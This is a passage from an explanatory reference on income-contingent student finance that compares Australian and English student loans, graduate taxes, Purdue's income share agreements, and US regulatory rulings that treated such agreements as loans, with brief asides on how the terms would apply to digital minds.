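| $69,529 to $129,717 | 15 cents for each dollar above $69,528 |
| $129,718 to $186,050 | $9,028 plus 17 cents for each dollar above $129,717 |
| $186,051 and over | 10 percent of all income |

Until mid-2025, an Australian borrower who crossed the repayment threshold owed a percentage of their whole income, as under most American income share agreements. Now all but the highest earners pay only on the income above the threshold. In an example from the ATO's *Study and training loans*, a borrower on $80,000 pays $1,950 a year instead of $2,800. The government also cut every debt that existed on 1 June 2025 by 20 percent.

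### England's loans

English borrowers cannot choose their repayment plan, which depends mainly on when they started their course. Most recent graduates have Plan 2 loans, and newer students have Plan 5 loans. The table's current rates come from the government's guide *Repaying your student loan*, its write-off rules from an archived copy of the guide from August 2026, and its thresholds for next year from EconoTimes' *England Raises Plan 5 Student Loan Repayment Threshold to £26,025* (2026).

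| | Plan 2 | Plan 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Course started | September 2012 to July 2023 | August 2023 or later |
| Yearly repayment | 9% of income above £29,385 | 9% of income above £25,000 |
| Threshold from April 2027 | £29,385 | £26,025 |
| Interest after leaving the course | 4.1% to 6%, depending on income | 4.1% |
| Government writes off the balance after | 30 years | 40 years |

Employers deduct repayments from wages along with tax, and self-employed people pay through their tax returns. Borrowers who move abroad must report their income and keep paying if they earn enough. The government cancels the loan if the borrower dies, and may cancel it if illness or disability leaves them unable to work.

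The 4.1 percent matches Retail Prices Index inflation, so Plan 5 borrowers pay no real interest. Plan 2 normally adds up to three percentage points for higher earners, but the government has capped the rate at 6 percent until August 2027.

Plan 5 borrowers get less relief than Plan 2 borrowers because they start paying at a lower income and continue for up to ten years longer. The government expects 65 percent of the first Plan 5 students to repay in full, compared with 27 percent of those who started a year earlier on Plan 2, according to Save the Student's *Student Loan repayment guide 2025*.

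### A low earner and a high earner on Plan 5

The Department for Education's *Student loan forecasts* puts the average balance of Plan 5 students who started in 2025 at £45,800 when repayment begins. Suppose two graduates each owe that amount. One earns £30,000 and the other £80,000, and their pay and the repayment threshold both rise with inflation. Interest only matches inflation, so the balance does not grow in real terms and everything can be worked out in today's pounds.

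The low earner pays 9 percent of £5,000, or £450 a year. After 40 years she has paid £18,000, and the government writes off the remaining £27,800. The high earner pays 9 percent of £55,000, or £4,950 a year, and clears the debt in a little over nine years.

De Silva writes the Australian rule as a formula, which looks like this with the English terms:

repayment = the smaller of 9% × (income − threshold) and the remaining balance

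The first quantity is a share of income, as in an equity contract. The second limits the total a high earner can pay, which makes the contract a loan. In this example, anyone whose income stays above about £37,700 pays £45,800 in total, whether they earn £40,000 or £400,000. Anyone whose income stays below that pays less, which is how the loan insures borrowers against low earnings.

Most people's pay grows over a career, so the low earner here is unusually unlucky. The Department for Education forecasts that 56 percent of young graduates of three-year courses who earn £25,000 to £30,000 five years into repayment will repay a Plan 5 loan in full.

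Annual statements can make the debt look worse than it is. A borrower who owes £45,800 and earns £39,039, the median full-time salary, will see the balance rise by £419 this year. But prices are rising faster than the balance, so if the borrower's salary keeps pace with inflation, they are on course to clear the debt in about 36 years. Plan 2 can be harsher because its interest can exceed inflation. Some Plan 2 borrowers will repay more than they borrowed, even after adjusting for inflation, and still not clear the debt.

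### A graduate tax has no balance

A graduate tax would take a percentage of graduates' income for a set period, or for life, regardless of how much their education cost. It is closer to Friedman's plan. The table applies two such taxes to the same graduates, both lasting 40 years and using the same £25,000 threshold. It excludes any interest the government pays above inflation.

| | Graduate on £30,000 pays | Graduate on £80,000 pays | Result for other taxpayers |
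|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 5 loan | £18,000 | £45,800 | £27,800 loss |
| Graduate tax at 9% | £18,000 | £198,000 | £124,400 gain |
| Graduate tax at about 3.8% | £7,600 | £84,000 | Breaks even |

Under the 3.8 percent tax, high earners pay for low earners' insurance and would rather pay tuition upfront, so a graduate tax probably has to be compulsory.

Justine Greening, a former education secretary, has proposed replacing student loans with a fund that all graduates would pay into (Beyond the Vote, *Correspondence from Rt Hon Justine Greening, former Secretary of State for Education*, 2026).

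De Silva used an economic model to compare income-contingent loans with an equity contract that takes an uncapped share of income for a fixed number of years. The equity contract benefited borrowers more on average, but the gains were much more uneven. He suspects that the equity contract would also encourage people to borrow more, an effect his model does not capture, and he considers the loan the safer design.

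### Who pays when balances go unpaid

In Australia and England, taxpayers cover unpaid student debts, whereas at Yale the other members of the group covered them, up to a limit. De Silva reports that by 2004, about a quarter of Australian student debt was forecast to remain unpaid when borrowers died. The British government describes writing off unpaid loans as a "deliberate investment in our people and the economy" in its announcement *Interest rate cap introduced to protect Plan 2 borrowers*.

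This subsidy also mostly solves the problem of adverse selection. A student who expects to earn a lot loses nothing in real terms by taking a HELP or Plan 5 loan, so she has no reason to stay out. In Australia, students paid less than 10 percent of their charges upfront in 2022. A private funder could not offer the same terms, because it would lose £27,800 on the low earner in the example and make nothing on the high earner. The two schemes are good evidence that a state can insure millions of students against low pay, but not that an investor could do so at a profit.

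The write-off rules would matter a great deal to a digital mind that does not age. England's rule would release it from the debt after 40 years, but under Australia's rule, a mind that earned too little to repay its loan might never be free of it.

### Do borrowers work less?

De Silva studied moral hazard using Australian tax records from 1991 to 2019, which cover about four million borrowers. In 2005 the government raised the repayment threshold from about $26,000 to $35,000. Because borrowers above the threshold at the time paid on their whole income, earning one dollar more than $35,000 triggered a repayment of about $1,400.

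Unusually many borrowers had incomes just below the old threshold, and after the change the cluster moved to just below the new one. De Silva gives two reasons to think that many of these borrowers worked less, though some might have hidden income or shifted it to another year. The clustering was larger in jobs with flexible hours, such as restaurant work, and almost absent among software engineers, whose hours are harder to adjust. In 2016 census data, borrowers just below the threshold also worked 2 to 3 percent fewer hours than those just above it, equivalent to one to two fewer weeks a year.

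These effects are modest for such a large penalty. De Silva estimates a labour supply elasticity of 0.11, which means that a temporary 10 percent rise in the reward for work increases hours by about 1 percent. Many people also stayed just above the threshold, even though earning slightly less would have given them more free time and more cash that year. He attributes this to the difficulty of changing one's hours.

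The loan balance also weakens the incentive to earn less, because a borrower who will eventually repay everything only postpones a payment by doing so. In de Silva's model, clustering falls by 60 percent if borrowers expect to clear their debts. Under a graduate tax, or an income share agreement whose cap the graduate will never reach, a payment avoided this year never has to be made later, so moral hazard should be stronger.

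Britton and Gruber (2020), in *Do income contingent student loans reduce labor supply?*, found no sign that British borrowers near the repayment threshold worked less. They linked people who borrowed between 1998 and 2008 to tax records running to 2014, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Do Income Contingent Student Loan Programs Distort Earnings?* (2019). They checked whether earnings clustered at the thresholds and compared how earnings changed over time for different groups of borrowers.

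The two findings are fairly consistent. A British borrower who earned £1 above the threshold owed 9 pence, so had little reason to keep their income just below it. Neither finding establishes how a 9 percent charge affects someone well above the threshold or someone choosing between careers.

Australia's 2025 reform removed the sudden charge that de Silva studied, but made some extra work less rewarding. A borrower on $80,000 who earns another $1,000 repays an extra $150 under the current rules, up from $40 under the 2024–25 rules.

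De Silva concludes that the insurance is worth its cost. Compared with fixed payments over 25 years that cost the government the same, his best income-contingent loan raises borrowers' welfare by the equivalent of a 1.3 percent increase in lifetime consumption. Without moral hazard, the ideal repayment threshold would be 40 percent higher. The calculation holds people's education and borrowing choices fixed, so it applies best to existing debts.

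### Changing the terms after signing

A government can change the terms of a loan after the student has signed the contract, which a private funder normally cannot do. *Student loans*, the official English guide to terms for 2024–25, tells borrowers that the regulations, and with them the terms of their loans, may change.

In November 2025 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced that the Plan 2 repayment threshold would stay at £29,385 for three years from April 2027. It had been due to rise with inflation, according to Which?'s *Student loan repayment changes from 2027*. The freeze covers people who took out their loans more than a decade ago.

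For every £1,000 by which the repayment threshold falls behind prices, a borrower earning above it pays up to £90 more a year. High earners clear their debts sooner, while people who would never have cleared them pay more in total, so a freeze weakens the loans' insurance against low earnings. Wonkhe's *Wales rejected the Plan 2 freeze* (2026) cites an estimate for Wales by the consultancy London Economics. For students who started in 2025–26, it found that a freeze adds £3,300 to the average man's lifetime repayments and £5,100 to the average woman's, but barely affects high earners.

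Governments have a political incentive to make such changes because official accounting rules let the Treasury record the whole expected gain in the year it changes the threshold, although borrowers pay it over decades. Wonkhe puts the gain from Reeves's freeze at £5.6 billion when she announced it, increasing to £7.1 billion by the 2026 Budget because inflation had risen.

Borrowers had agreed to terms that allowed the threshold freeze, but many seem not to have realised this. In *No breathing space for graduates* (2026), Tom Gordon, a Plan 2 graduate, recalls being told that the terms were "fair, affordable and fixed". In July 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee said the government had a "moral obligation" to reverse the freeze, according to Times Higher Education's *Reverse student loan threshold freeze and scrap RPI, MPs urge*. The committee also wanted an explicit warning to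 new borrowers that their terms could change retrospectively. In September, Times Higher Education's *UK government to clarify terms of ‘mis-sold’ student loans* (2026) reported that the government had agreed to make its guidance clearer but had made no decision on the freeze.

Borrowers also have little regulatory protection, because the loans are exempt from consumer credit law and from the rules of Britain's financial regulator (Young, 2026, *Treasury Committee brands student loans ‘mis-sold’ in scathing report*).

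The usual reply is that voters can remove a government that treats borrowers badly. This is partly true. Governments have changed terms in borrowers' favour, as Australia did with its debt cut. About 52,000 people, mostly graduates, wrote to the Treasury Committee about their experiences. Britain's 6 percent interest cap followed months of criticism, although the Institute for Fiscal Studies (2026) noted that it reduces the interest added to the balances of higher-earning graduates, who are not the people the freeze hurts most.

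Wales is a less encouraging case. In February 2026 its Labour first minister refused to copy the English freeze, and the rival party Plaid Cymru supported the refusal. By November Plaid was in government and imposed the freeze anyway, so Welsh voters who opposed it got it whichever of the two parties they had backed. Plaid said that the shared collection system could not handle separate Welsh and English thresholds. Wonkhe doubts this, because Scotland got its own threshold in 2021, and suspects the real reason was that Wales has to pay for any terms more generous than England's.

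Voting therefore protects borrowers, but unreliably, especially when other taxpayers gain from what borrowers lose. Digital minds that owed the state for their creation would lack even this protection unless they could vote.

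## Purdue University's income share agreements and who chose them

Purdue University, a public university in Indiana, offered its students income share agreements (ISAs) from 2016 to 2022. No government had promised to cover what low earners failed to pay, as governments had in Australia and England, and no student's bill depended on what classmates paid, as it had at Yale. Purdue also kept records of the students who saw their terms and declined. These records are the most direct evidence available on whether people who expect low pay are the most eager to sell a share of it.

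### How Back a Boiler worked

Purdue named its income share agreement (ISA) programme Back a Boiler, after its sports teams, the Boilermakers. In 2015 the university's president, Mitch Daniels, mentioned ISAs in passing to a congressional subcommittee, and so many journalists followed up that he decided to start a programme. The head of Purdue's foundation and the university's chief lawyer agreed at once, then left his office and looked up what an ISA was on their phones. Kevin Mumford, a Purdue economist who has studied the programme, told this story to Horn in *The Effectiveness of Purdue's Income Share Agreement Program*.

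The Purdue Research Foundation, which manages the university's investments, ran the fund. Purdue paid out $20.8 million in all. Some of the money came from outside investors, mostly foundations that wanted to see the idea tried and did not expect much profit. The university later set up a companion fund for donors after two alumni asked to take part, according to Purdue University's *Purdue announces philanthropic component to Back a Boiler* (2017).

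Only students who had used up their grants and cheaper federal loans could apply. For most, the alternative was a Parent PLUS loan, a federal loan that a parent takes out and has to repay. According to *Back a Boiler* (Edelman, 2022), an account by the foundation's president, students also had to be American citizens or permanent residents, study full time and have chosen a major, which ruled out first-years.

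Mumford (2020) explains in *Student Selection into an Income Share Agreement* that, for each $10,000 received, a student owed between 2.5 and 5.4 percent of income for 80 to 116 months. The income threshold was $20,000. Purdue capped payments at 2.5 times the sum received and later lowered the cap to 2.3 times. Students could sign again in later years until their combined share reached 15 percent of income.

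A graduate who was looking for work, or working full time for less than $20,000, paid nothing, and those months still counted towards the contract's term. This is more generous than many of the contracts Ritter and Webber described, in which unemployment extends the term. If a graduate left work to study or raise a child, Purdue paused the term for up to five years.

### A mathematics graduate at two salaries

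In the first two years, Purdue offered mathematics students $10,000 in return for 3 percent of their income for eight years. Mumford compares this with a Parent PLUS loan with 7.1 percent interest and a 4.2 percent fee. The lender adds the fee and a year's interest to the balance, and the parent then pays about $1,595 a year for ten years. In the table below, the graduate's pay rises by 2 percent a year and, following Mumford, a dollar due in a year is worth 95 cents today.

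| Starting salary | PLUS loan, total paid | ISA, total paid | PLUS loan, value today | ISA, value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | about $15,950 | about $10,300 | about $12,200 | about $8,200 |
| $90,000 | about $15,950 | about $23,200 | about $12,200 | about $18,400 |

In present value, the two contracts cost the same for a graduate with a starting salary of about $59,400. Purdue's mathematics graduates started on $66,287 on average, so a student who expected an average career would pay roughly $1,400 extra for the insurance. The cap helps very few people at this price, because a graduate must start on about $97,000 to reach it within eight years.

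The ISA also changes who owes the money. A student who chose it took on an obligation that would otherwise have been a parent's.

### Charging by subject

Purdue sorted its majors into eight groups by expected earnings and charged the lower-earning groups a larger share of their income. For each $10,000 of funding, chemical engineers paid between 2.57 and 3.93 percent of their income and sociologists between 4.52 and 5.42 percent, according to *Promising New Insights From Purdue University's ISA Program* (Pollack, 2025). Pollack wrote the report for Jobs for the Future, a nonprofit that favours this kind of finance. Within each major, students nearer graduation got better terms because they would start paying sooner and were less likely to switch to a lower-paid subject.

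The trade publication Higher Ed Dive reported at the launch that a history student entering the final year would owe 3.97 percent of income for nine years in return for $10,000, or about $13,500 in all. That total implies an average salary of about $37,800. At a steady salary of $50,000, the same student would pay about $17,900, while a mathematics graduate with the same salary and funding would pay $12,000.

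Critics in Truthout objected that Purdue was not sharing the risk of low earnings, since it had already built that risk into the terms. They are partly right, because a history student gets worse terms for choosing a subject that usually leads to lower pay. But the contract does insure that student against earning less than other history graduates.

A single percentage for all majors would have been hard to sustain, though. Mumford expects that only students heading for low-paid fields would have accepted it. Edelman says Purdue also did not want students in well-paid fields to subsidise the rest. According to Pollack, the pricing came close to its target, and students in different majors have paid back fairly similar amounts.

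### Complaints, replies and the end of new contracts

Grace Gusler signed an income share agreement (ISA) for $5,000 before her second year at Purdue. In 2022 she told The Hechinger Report that she was paying about $80 a month and, at her salary then, would pay more than $10,000 in total. She had paid off most of her student loans early, but leaving the ISA early would cost her the full cap of $12,500. Student advocates call this a prepayment penalty, which federal rules forbid on student loans.

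Because the exit price is high, graduates who find good jobs cannot leave cheaply, whereas Yale's students could until shortly before graduation. For Gusler, leaving costs more than she expects to pay by staying, so she has no useful way out.

The Student Borrower Protection Center (2022), an advocacy group, said that the contracts were private student loans and that Purdue's conduct was unlawful. It wanted students to get their money back, from Purdue itself if the owners of the contracts refused to refund them.

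Edelman defends the programme by arguing that a loan leaves all the risk with the student, whereas an ISA moves part of it to the investor and caps what a successful graduate can owe. He accepts that ISAs don't suit everyone and that Purdue at first overwhelmed applicants with information. From the second year, students had to pass a quiz on the terms before signing.

Purdue stopped issuing contracts in June 2022. Tamez-Robledo (2022) reported in *Purdue University Suspends Income-Share Agreements, Its Loan Alternative* that the university's servicing company, Vemo Education, had handled new agreements, and that its replacement would only manage existing ones. Edelman told The Hechinger Report that a second reason was a federal order treating other companies' ISAs as loans, which had interrupted talks with investors about a new round of funding. Mumford told Horn that demand had also fallen,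 because pandemic aid went to the same students, and that Daniels's successor was less attached to the idea.

Adverse selection is not among these reasons. Purdue had kept its percentages at the 2016 level through the 2018–19 academic year, according to the Purdue Research Foundation's *Purdue's Back a Boiler to hold rates flat for second year* (2018), so the programme did not end in the spiral of rising prices and departing high earners that economists had predicted. But a fund with patient backers could hold its prices even if the students signing were mostly those who expected low earnings, so the steady price is weak evidence against adverse selection on its own.

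### Who said yes

In the program's first two years, students had to apply to find out their percentage and the length of their contract. Many applied, saw the terms and declined, so Mumford's study could compare these interested students with those who signed. Purdue made 860 offers to 767 students (some applied twice), and students accepted 442 of the offers, or 51 percent. The average contract provided about $13,000.

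Students who signed had slightly higher average grades than those who declined, 2.92 against 2.86 on a four-point scale, and almost identical test scores. If students with poor prospects had been the keenest to sign, the signers' records should have been weaker. Mumford then used regressions to compare students who were alike in other respects, and again found no sign that weaker students were more likely to sign.

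Students did respond to price. Students in the same major were 23 percentage points less likely to sign when the share of income they would owe was one percentage point higher. Mumford also found some adverse selection between majors. Purdue charged every major in a group the same share, although some paid better than others. If one major's graduates earned $10,000 more than another's in the same group, its students were about 6 percentage points less likely to sign. Purdue could have reduced this selection by using more groups.

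Mumford also surveyed the applicants, and about 60 percent replied. Students who signed were no more averse to debt or risk than those who didn't, and both groups expected starting salaries of about $57,000. The clearest difference was that students who signed had parents who were less involved in their college finances and, the students thought, less willing to co-sign a loan. For many of them, the choice may have depended on whether a parent would borrow, which has little to do with the student's own prospects.

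This is encouraging for anyone who wants to sell ISAs, but grades and test scores are a weak test of adverse selection because a university already has them and could set its prices accordingly. It is harder for the funder to account for things only the students know, such as a plan to work part time or an uncle with a law firm. The survey captures some of this information, but only for the 493 people who answered.

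The study also leaves out anyone who never applied. A student with a very good job waiting could guess that an ISA was a bad deal without seeing the exact percentage. Edelman quotes Andrew Hoyler, a pilot who financed part of his Purdue degree with an ISA, advising that one might not suit people who will be making $90,000 straight out of college. This is sensible advice for the student, but the fund faces adverse selection when people who expect high earnings follow it.

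Mumford warns that his result probably does not apply to most other programmes. Purdue offered its agreements to older students who had already chosen a major, at a university where switching into a better-paid one is difficult. Agreements for first-year students would be much harder to price.

### Lower starting pay

Mumford found that graduates who had signed an agreement took jobs with starting salaries about $4,750 lower than those of other graduates from the same major. He found no such effect on their grades, so they do not seem to have worked less hard at college. He thinks moral hazard is the more likely explanation. A graduate who owes a share of income gives up less money by choosing a job with shorter hours or in a cheaper city.

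The $4,750 gap is probably too large for this to explain all of it. It is nearly 9 percent of the average starting salary in these students' majors, while a typical contract took about 5 percent of income. De Silva's estimate for Australian borrowers implies that a 5 percent cut in the reward for work reduces hours by only about half a percent. People can change jobs more easily than hours, so the Australian figure may be too low here, but probably not by enough to account for the difference.

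Some of the students who signed may already have been planning on lower-paid work. That would be adverse selection on something that grades and test scores don't capture, though the similar salary expectations in the survey are evidence against this. The estimate is also uncertain, since it rests on 182 graduates who reported a salary, and a second method gave a similar figure that was not statistically significant. A later version of the paper, Mumford's *Student Selection into an Income Share Agreement*, puts the gap at $5,000 but still calls the evidence on moral hazard preliminary.

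### Whether the contract is called a loan

Purdue put "this is not a loan" at the top of each offer and gave examples showing that payments would be lower if income was lower. Mumford thinks this presentation may have had a large effect on how many students signed, citing an experiment by the economist Katharine Abraham and colleagues. He also cites an experiment by Caetano, Palacios and Patrinos, in which describing a contract as a loan or debt changed how willing student loan candidates were to enter into it.

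*Navigating Higher Education Insurance* (2024) reports a more recent experiment that asked 2,776 students at a nonprofit university to choose between an ISA and a federal loan with payments linked to income. Some students read a neutral description, while others read one that stressed how the ISA protected people with low incomes. The second description raised the number choosing the ISA by 43 percent.

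The choice was hypothetical, and people may think harder before committing real income. Still, the loan in the experiment also lowered payments for people on low incomes, so much of the extra demand may have come from drawing attention to a protection that both options offered.

Purdue's 51 percent acceptance rate is hard to interpret because some students probably wanted the insurance, while others may have wanted something that wasn't a loan. In Mumford's survey, only about 40 percent of students could say roughly how long a debt takes to double at 20 percent interest. Sixteen percent of those who had signed an agreement said they did not know, compared with 7 percent of those who had declined.

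### How private knowledge breaks the market

Purdue's records cover one university and a few hundred students. Herbst and Hendren instead used their national survey to measure what students know before anyone offers them a contract.

They first compare students who would look alike to a funder, with similar colleges, subjects and backgrounds. If students who predict higher salaries, say $70,000 rather than $40,000, go on to earn more, they knew something the funder did not. The same test applies to finishing a degree, finding work and repaying loans. Students had private knowledge about all of these outcomes.

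Survey answers measure beliefs only roughly, because people round, guess and boast. These errors weaken the link between students' predictions and their results, so a simple comparison makes students look less well informed than they are. Herbst and Hendren correct for the errors to estimate how much students' real expectations differ.

They then work out whether any price could keep enough students in the market, given that students are willing to pay something for insurance. Suppose five students look identical on paper, and a funder offers each one cash in exchange for 5 percent of their income over ten years. The students privately expect to make payments with present values of $6,000, $8,000, $10,000, $12,000 and $14,000. Each dislikes risk enough to accept 10 percent less than their expected payments are worth. The funder starts by offering the average, $10,000.

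| Cash offered | Students who accept, by what they expect to pay | Average value of their payments |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $6,000, $8,000 and $10,000 | $8,000 |
| $8,000 | $6,000 and $8,000 | $7,000 |
| $7,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |

The funder loses money on each offer and has to offer less cash the next time, until only the worst-paid student is left. If the students feared low pay enough that each would accept 30 percent less, all five would take the first offer and the funder would break even.

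So the market survives only if students value the insurance more than the money they lose by sharing a contract with people who expect to earn less. In the example, the middle student expects to pay $10,000, but the funder can afford to give only $8,000 each to that student and the two below. The middle student therefore expects to repay $1.25 for every dollar received, compared with Herbst and Hendren's figure of $1.64 for a typical American student. They also calculate that government subsidies could open up the market and leave people considerably better off.

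The calculation assumes that students act on what they know, but Purdue's students may often not have done so. If an ISA market survives because students don't work out which contract is cheaper for them, the funder is safe from adverse selection, but the students are poorly protected from a bad deal.

### What Purdue's fund earned

Mumford projected in 2020 that more than 90 percent of applicants would pay less in total with a PLUS loan than with an ISA. His newer work, based on actual payments, shows better results for students. As of 2024, according to Pollack, between 58 and 74 percent of participants had paid less than they would have under a comparable PLUS loan. The share depends on whether borrowers would have paused their loan payments whenever ISA students paused theirs. Participants who had paid less had saved $2,100 to $2,500 on average, and their starting salaries were $8,000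 to $12,000 lower than those of participants who had paid more.

Many contracts are still running, and payments rise with income, so Pollack expects the proportion of graduates who come out ahead to fall somewhat. The pandemic also put some graduates out of work, which reduced what they owed. Even so, the 2020 projection now looks too pessimistic.

The insurance worked for these students partly because the fund accepted a modest return. Mumford told Horn that Purdue was earning a little under 6 percent a year, that some graduates had already hit the cap, and that the university would probably have done better in the stock market. He sees little opportunity there for ordinary investors. His case for the programme is that it kept students in college. Participants were 3 percentage points more likely to graduate than similar applicants who declined, and the gain for Hispanic students was nearly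 17 points. Some participants had no parent who could borrow and would otherwise have had to leave for a semester to earn the money.

These results conflict with Herbst and Hendren less than they seem to. Purdue admitted only students it could price fairly well, competed with one of the more expensive federal loans, and raised money from backers who did not demand a market return. Even so, it disbursed only about $20 million in six years. Elsewhere, ISAs from private lenders have remained a small market compared with ordinary private loans, according to a review by the Philadelphia Fed.

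Demand may now grow because of new limits on federal loans. Since July 2026, parents have been able to borrow no more than $20,000 a year and $65,000 in total for each student through PLUS loans, according to Brookings. Pollack estimates that the new limits will affect about one student in ten and push many of them towards private lenders.

Students with fewer alternatives are also safer customers for an ISA fund. Adverse selection happens because people with good prospects can refuse, but a student whose parents cannot borrow may sign even if she expects to earn a lot. A new digital mind would be the extreme case because it could not refuse its creation debt. High earners could not opt out, so the creator would get a full cross-section of good and bad risks. This inability to refuse would make the contract easier to finance than a student's, but also harder to justify. Outside investors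 would still have to worry that the creator might know which minds were likely to earn little and be keenest to sell shares in those.

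## How American regulators came to treat income share agreements as loans

Like Purdue, most American sellers of income share agreements (ISAs) told students that the agreements were not loans. Federal law requires private student lenders to disclose the cost of their loans in standard terms and forbids them to charge extra for early repayment. A company that was not lending could ignore both rules. Between 2021 and 2024, federal and Californian regulators rejected the sellers' claim, mostly through settlements with the companies.

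Sellers base their argument that ISAs are not loans on the students who earn little. Mayer Brown's *CFPB Finds that Income Share Agreements are Credit Products* (2021) points out that some students never pay anything under an ISA, some pay back less than they received, and others pay more. A borrower owes a definite sum from the first day. If nobody can tell at signing whether a student will ever have to pay, it is at least arguable that she has no debt.

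### The order against Better Future Forward

In September 2021, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that enforces consumer lending law, took up the question in a case against Better Future Forward, a Virginia nonprofit that had funded only about 170 students. The case ended in a settlement, the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2021).

Better Future Forward's main contract provided between $2,500 and $35,000. The student paid a percentage of her income in any month when she earned enough, until she reached a payment cap or 20 years had passed. The cap started at 110 percent of the amount she received and grew by 4.5 percent a year. The CFPB observed that this growth worked exactly like interest on a loan.

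The nonprofit's earlier contracts had no growing cap. Payments usually lasted 96 or 144 months, plus up to 60 more if the student had spent time below the income threshold. The CFPB treated these as loans too, so its view also covered ISAs without anything like a balance.

It relied on the definition of credit in the Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010. Under that definition, a company gives credit if it lets someone do any of these things:

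- put off paying a debt
- take on a debt and pay it later
- buy property or services and pay for them later

The CFPB quoted this definition and concluded in a single sentence that the ISAs met it. Mayer Brown remarked that the order "summarily states" the point. The CFPB did not explain how a student can have a debt before anyone knows whether she will have to pay.

English student loans show how an obligation that depends on income can still be a debt. A graduate in England who never earns more than the repayment threshold repays nothing, but people still call her obligation a loan because she accepted a duty to pay, depending on her income, when she took the money. Sellers of ISAs can reply that she has a balance, which limits what she owes, while a student with a pure income share has none. The definition doesn't settle this, because its first two parts use the word "debt" without defining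 it. I think the CFPB had a strong case on the main contract, where the cap worked like a balance, and a weaker one on the earlier contracts.

Once the ISAs counted as credit, the other violations followed. Better Future Forward had printed "THIS IS NOT A LOAN" across the top of its application documents, which the CFPB now considered deceptive. Its funds had also failed to give students three figures that lenders must disclose:

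- the amount financed, which is the credit the student receives
- the finance charge, which is the cost of the credit in dollars
- the annual percentage rate, which is that cost expressed as a yearly rate

Because the money was for education, the funds also had to warn students that they might still have to pay after going bankrupt, but the funds had not done so.

### Why the payment cap counted as a penalty

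The CFPB also found that the cap broke the ban on charging extra for early repayment. A student who received $10,000 from Better Future Forward, for example, would have had a cap of $11,000 from the first day, so ending the agreement a week later would have meant paying $1,000 extra.

If she earned too little to pay anything for a year and then bought out the contract, she paid $11,495, or about 15 percent annual interest. If she did so after ten years without payments, she paid about $17,083, or 5.5 percent a year. The extra 10 percent therefore raised the annual rate most for people who left soonest, and the CFPB removed it from every outstanding contract of this type.

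The CFPB did not object to payment caps as such. It found no prepayment penalty in Better Future Forward's smaller ISA, whose cap started at the amount received and grew by 7 percent a year. By this reasoning, Purdue's caps look much worse, since a student who ended her ISA early could owe two and a half times her funding.

The rule is a problem for ISAs, which rely on high earners to make up for losses on low earners. In the example at the start of this reference, a funder gave three students $20,000 each and collected $70,000 in all. If the graduate earning $120,000 could leave after a year by repaying the $20,000 with 7 percent interest, the funder would collect only $51,400 and lose money.

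Better Future Forward faced a version of this problem after the settlement. Students with its main contract could now pay at most 4.5 percent a year, and those with low incomes would pay less, so the contracts as a group had to earn less than 4.5 percent. A nonprofit can perhaps accept that return. A commercial funder could make the cap grow faster, since the ban covers charges for paying early rather than high interest, but it might then break state usury laws. Friedman had expected the same laws to hinder fixed loans.

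### What the settlement decided

In Better Future Forward's response (2021), its chief executive, Kevin James, said the nonprofit had been asking policymakers for clear rules. He said nobody had been certain how loan disclosures applied to contracts that share risk, and that the nonprofit was eager to work out the answer with the CFPB. The agency imposed no fine, citing the nonprofit's good faith and cooperation.

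The nonprofit neither admitted nor denied the findings, and no judge heard the arguments. A settlement binds the company that signs it but sets no precedent for courts. With only 170 students, the nonprofit also had little reason to pay to test the law in court. The order is therefore fairly weak evidence of how a court would rule, though it is good evidence of what the CFPB believed.

Other sellers could still expect the CFPB to treat their agreements as loans, because Dave Uejio, its acting director, announced that "regardless of the name on the label, these products are credit".

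### California and the Education Department

California had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier. Meratas, a New York company that ran ISA programmes for schools, had applied for the state licence required of student loan servicers, the companies that collect payments. In August 2021 the state's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation agreed to grant it a conditional licence for one year. In the agreement, the department found that ISAs made solely to pay for education after high school are student loans under state law, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *California DFPI announces agreement with program manager of income share agreements* (2021). Mondaq (2021) reports that the department relied on the servicing law's broad definition of a student loan.

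Meratas itself had asked for the licence, so this was also a weak test. It later agreed to give up the licence after filing its annual report almost four weeks late, according to California DFPI's *Consent Order* (2024). In 2022 California also proposed rules that named ISAs as a type of private student loan, according to Manatt's *California Proposes Updated Licensing and Servicing Regulations* (2022).

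The federal Education Department followed on 2 March 2022 with a notice to colleges, Federal Student Aid's *Income Share Agreements and Private Education Loan Requirements* (2022). This was the first time the department had claimed authority over ISAs as private education loans, according to Subject to Inquiry's *U.S. Department of Education Officially Asserts Authority Over Income Share Agreements* (2022). In practice, colleges that recommend a particular ISA provider must choose it for the students' benefit, give extra disclosures, follow a code of conduct and take no share of the provider's revenue.

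### BloomTech's contract

The largest of these cases concerned BloomTech, a for-profit coding school that opened in 2017 as Lambda School. It had signed more than 11,000 ISAs by 2023, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024). BloomTech looked for students with little money and no programming experience, including shop and restaurant workers. Its courses lasted six to nine months and usually cost $20,000 if paid upfront.

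Under the ISAs the school sold until 2022, graduates owed 17 percent of their pre-tax pay if they had a job in a related field that paid more than $50,000 a year. They stopped paying after 24 months of payments, once they had paid $30,000, or after five years, whichever came first. The table shows what these terms meant for graduates with steady salaries, assuming they all found jobs in a related field and started paying a year after the school provided the $20,000 of tuition.

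| Yearly salary | Monthly payment | Total paid | Annual percentage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45,000 | $0 | $0 | −100% |
| $55,000 | $779 | $18,700 | about −3% |
| $80,000 | $1,133 | $27,200 | about 15% |
| $100,000 | $1,417 | $30,000 | about 22% |

BloomTech advertised "No loans, no debt" on its website and told students there was no finance charge. The CFPB found that students who finished repaying had paid about $24,000 on average. It treated the $4,000 above the upfront price as a finance charge that BloomTech should have disclosed.

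That average is a little unfair to BloomTech, because it excludes graduates who never found a qualifying job. If half of graduates paid $24,000 and half paid nothing, the average would be $12,000, well below the price of the course. But students who succeeded paid more than the cash price, and the school had told them otherwise.

BloomTech's default terms are harder to defend. A graduate who missed one payment, or failed to report a change in income, immediately owed the whole $30,000 cap. Someone earning $55,000, who would have paid $18,700 in total, could owe more than the course had cost. BloomTech could also send the contract to debt collectors and report the default to credit agencies. Default turned the share of income into a fixed debt, which is hard to reconcile with the school's promise that students would "Graduate Risk-Free".

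The legal argument was also simpler than it had been for Better Future Forward. BloomTech sold a course and let students pay for it later, which fits the part of the definition of credit that covers buying services and deferring payment. This argument doesn't require deciding what a debt is, and the CFPB used it in its order.

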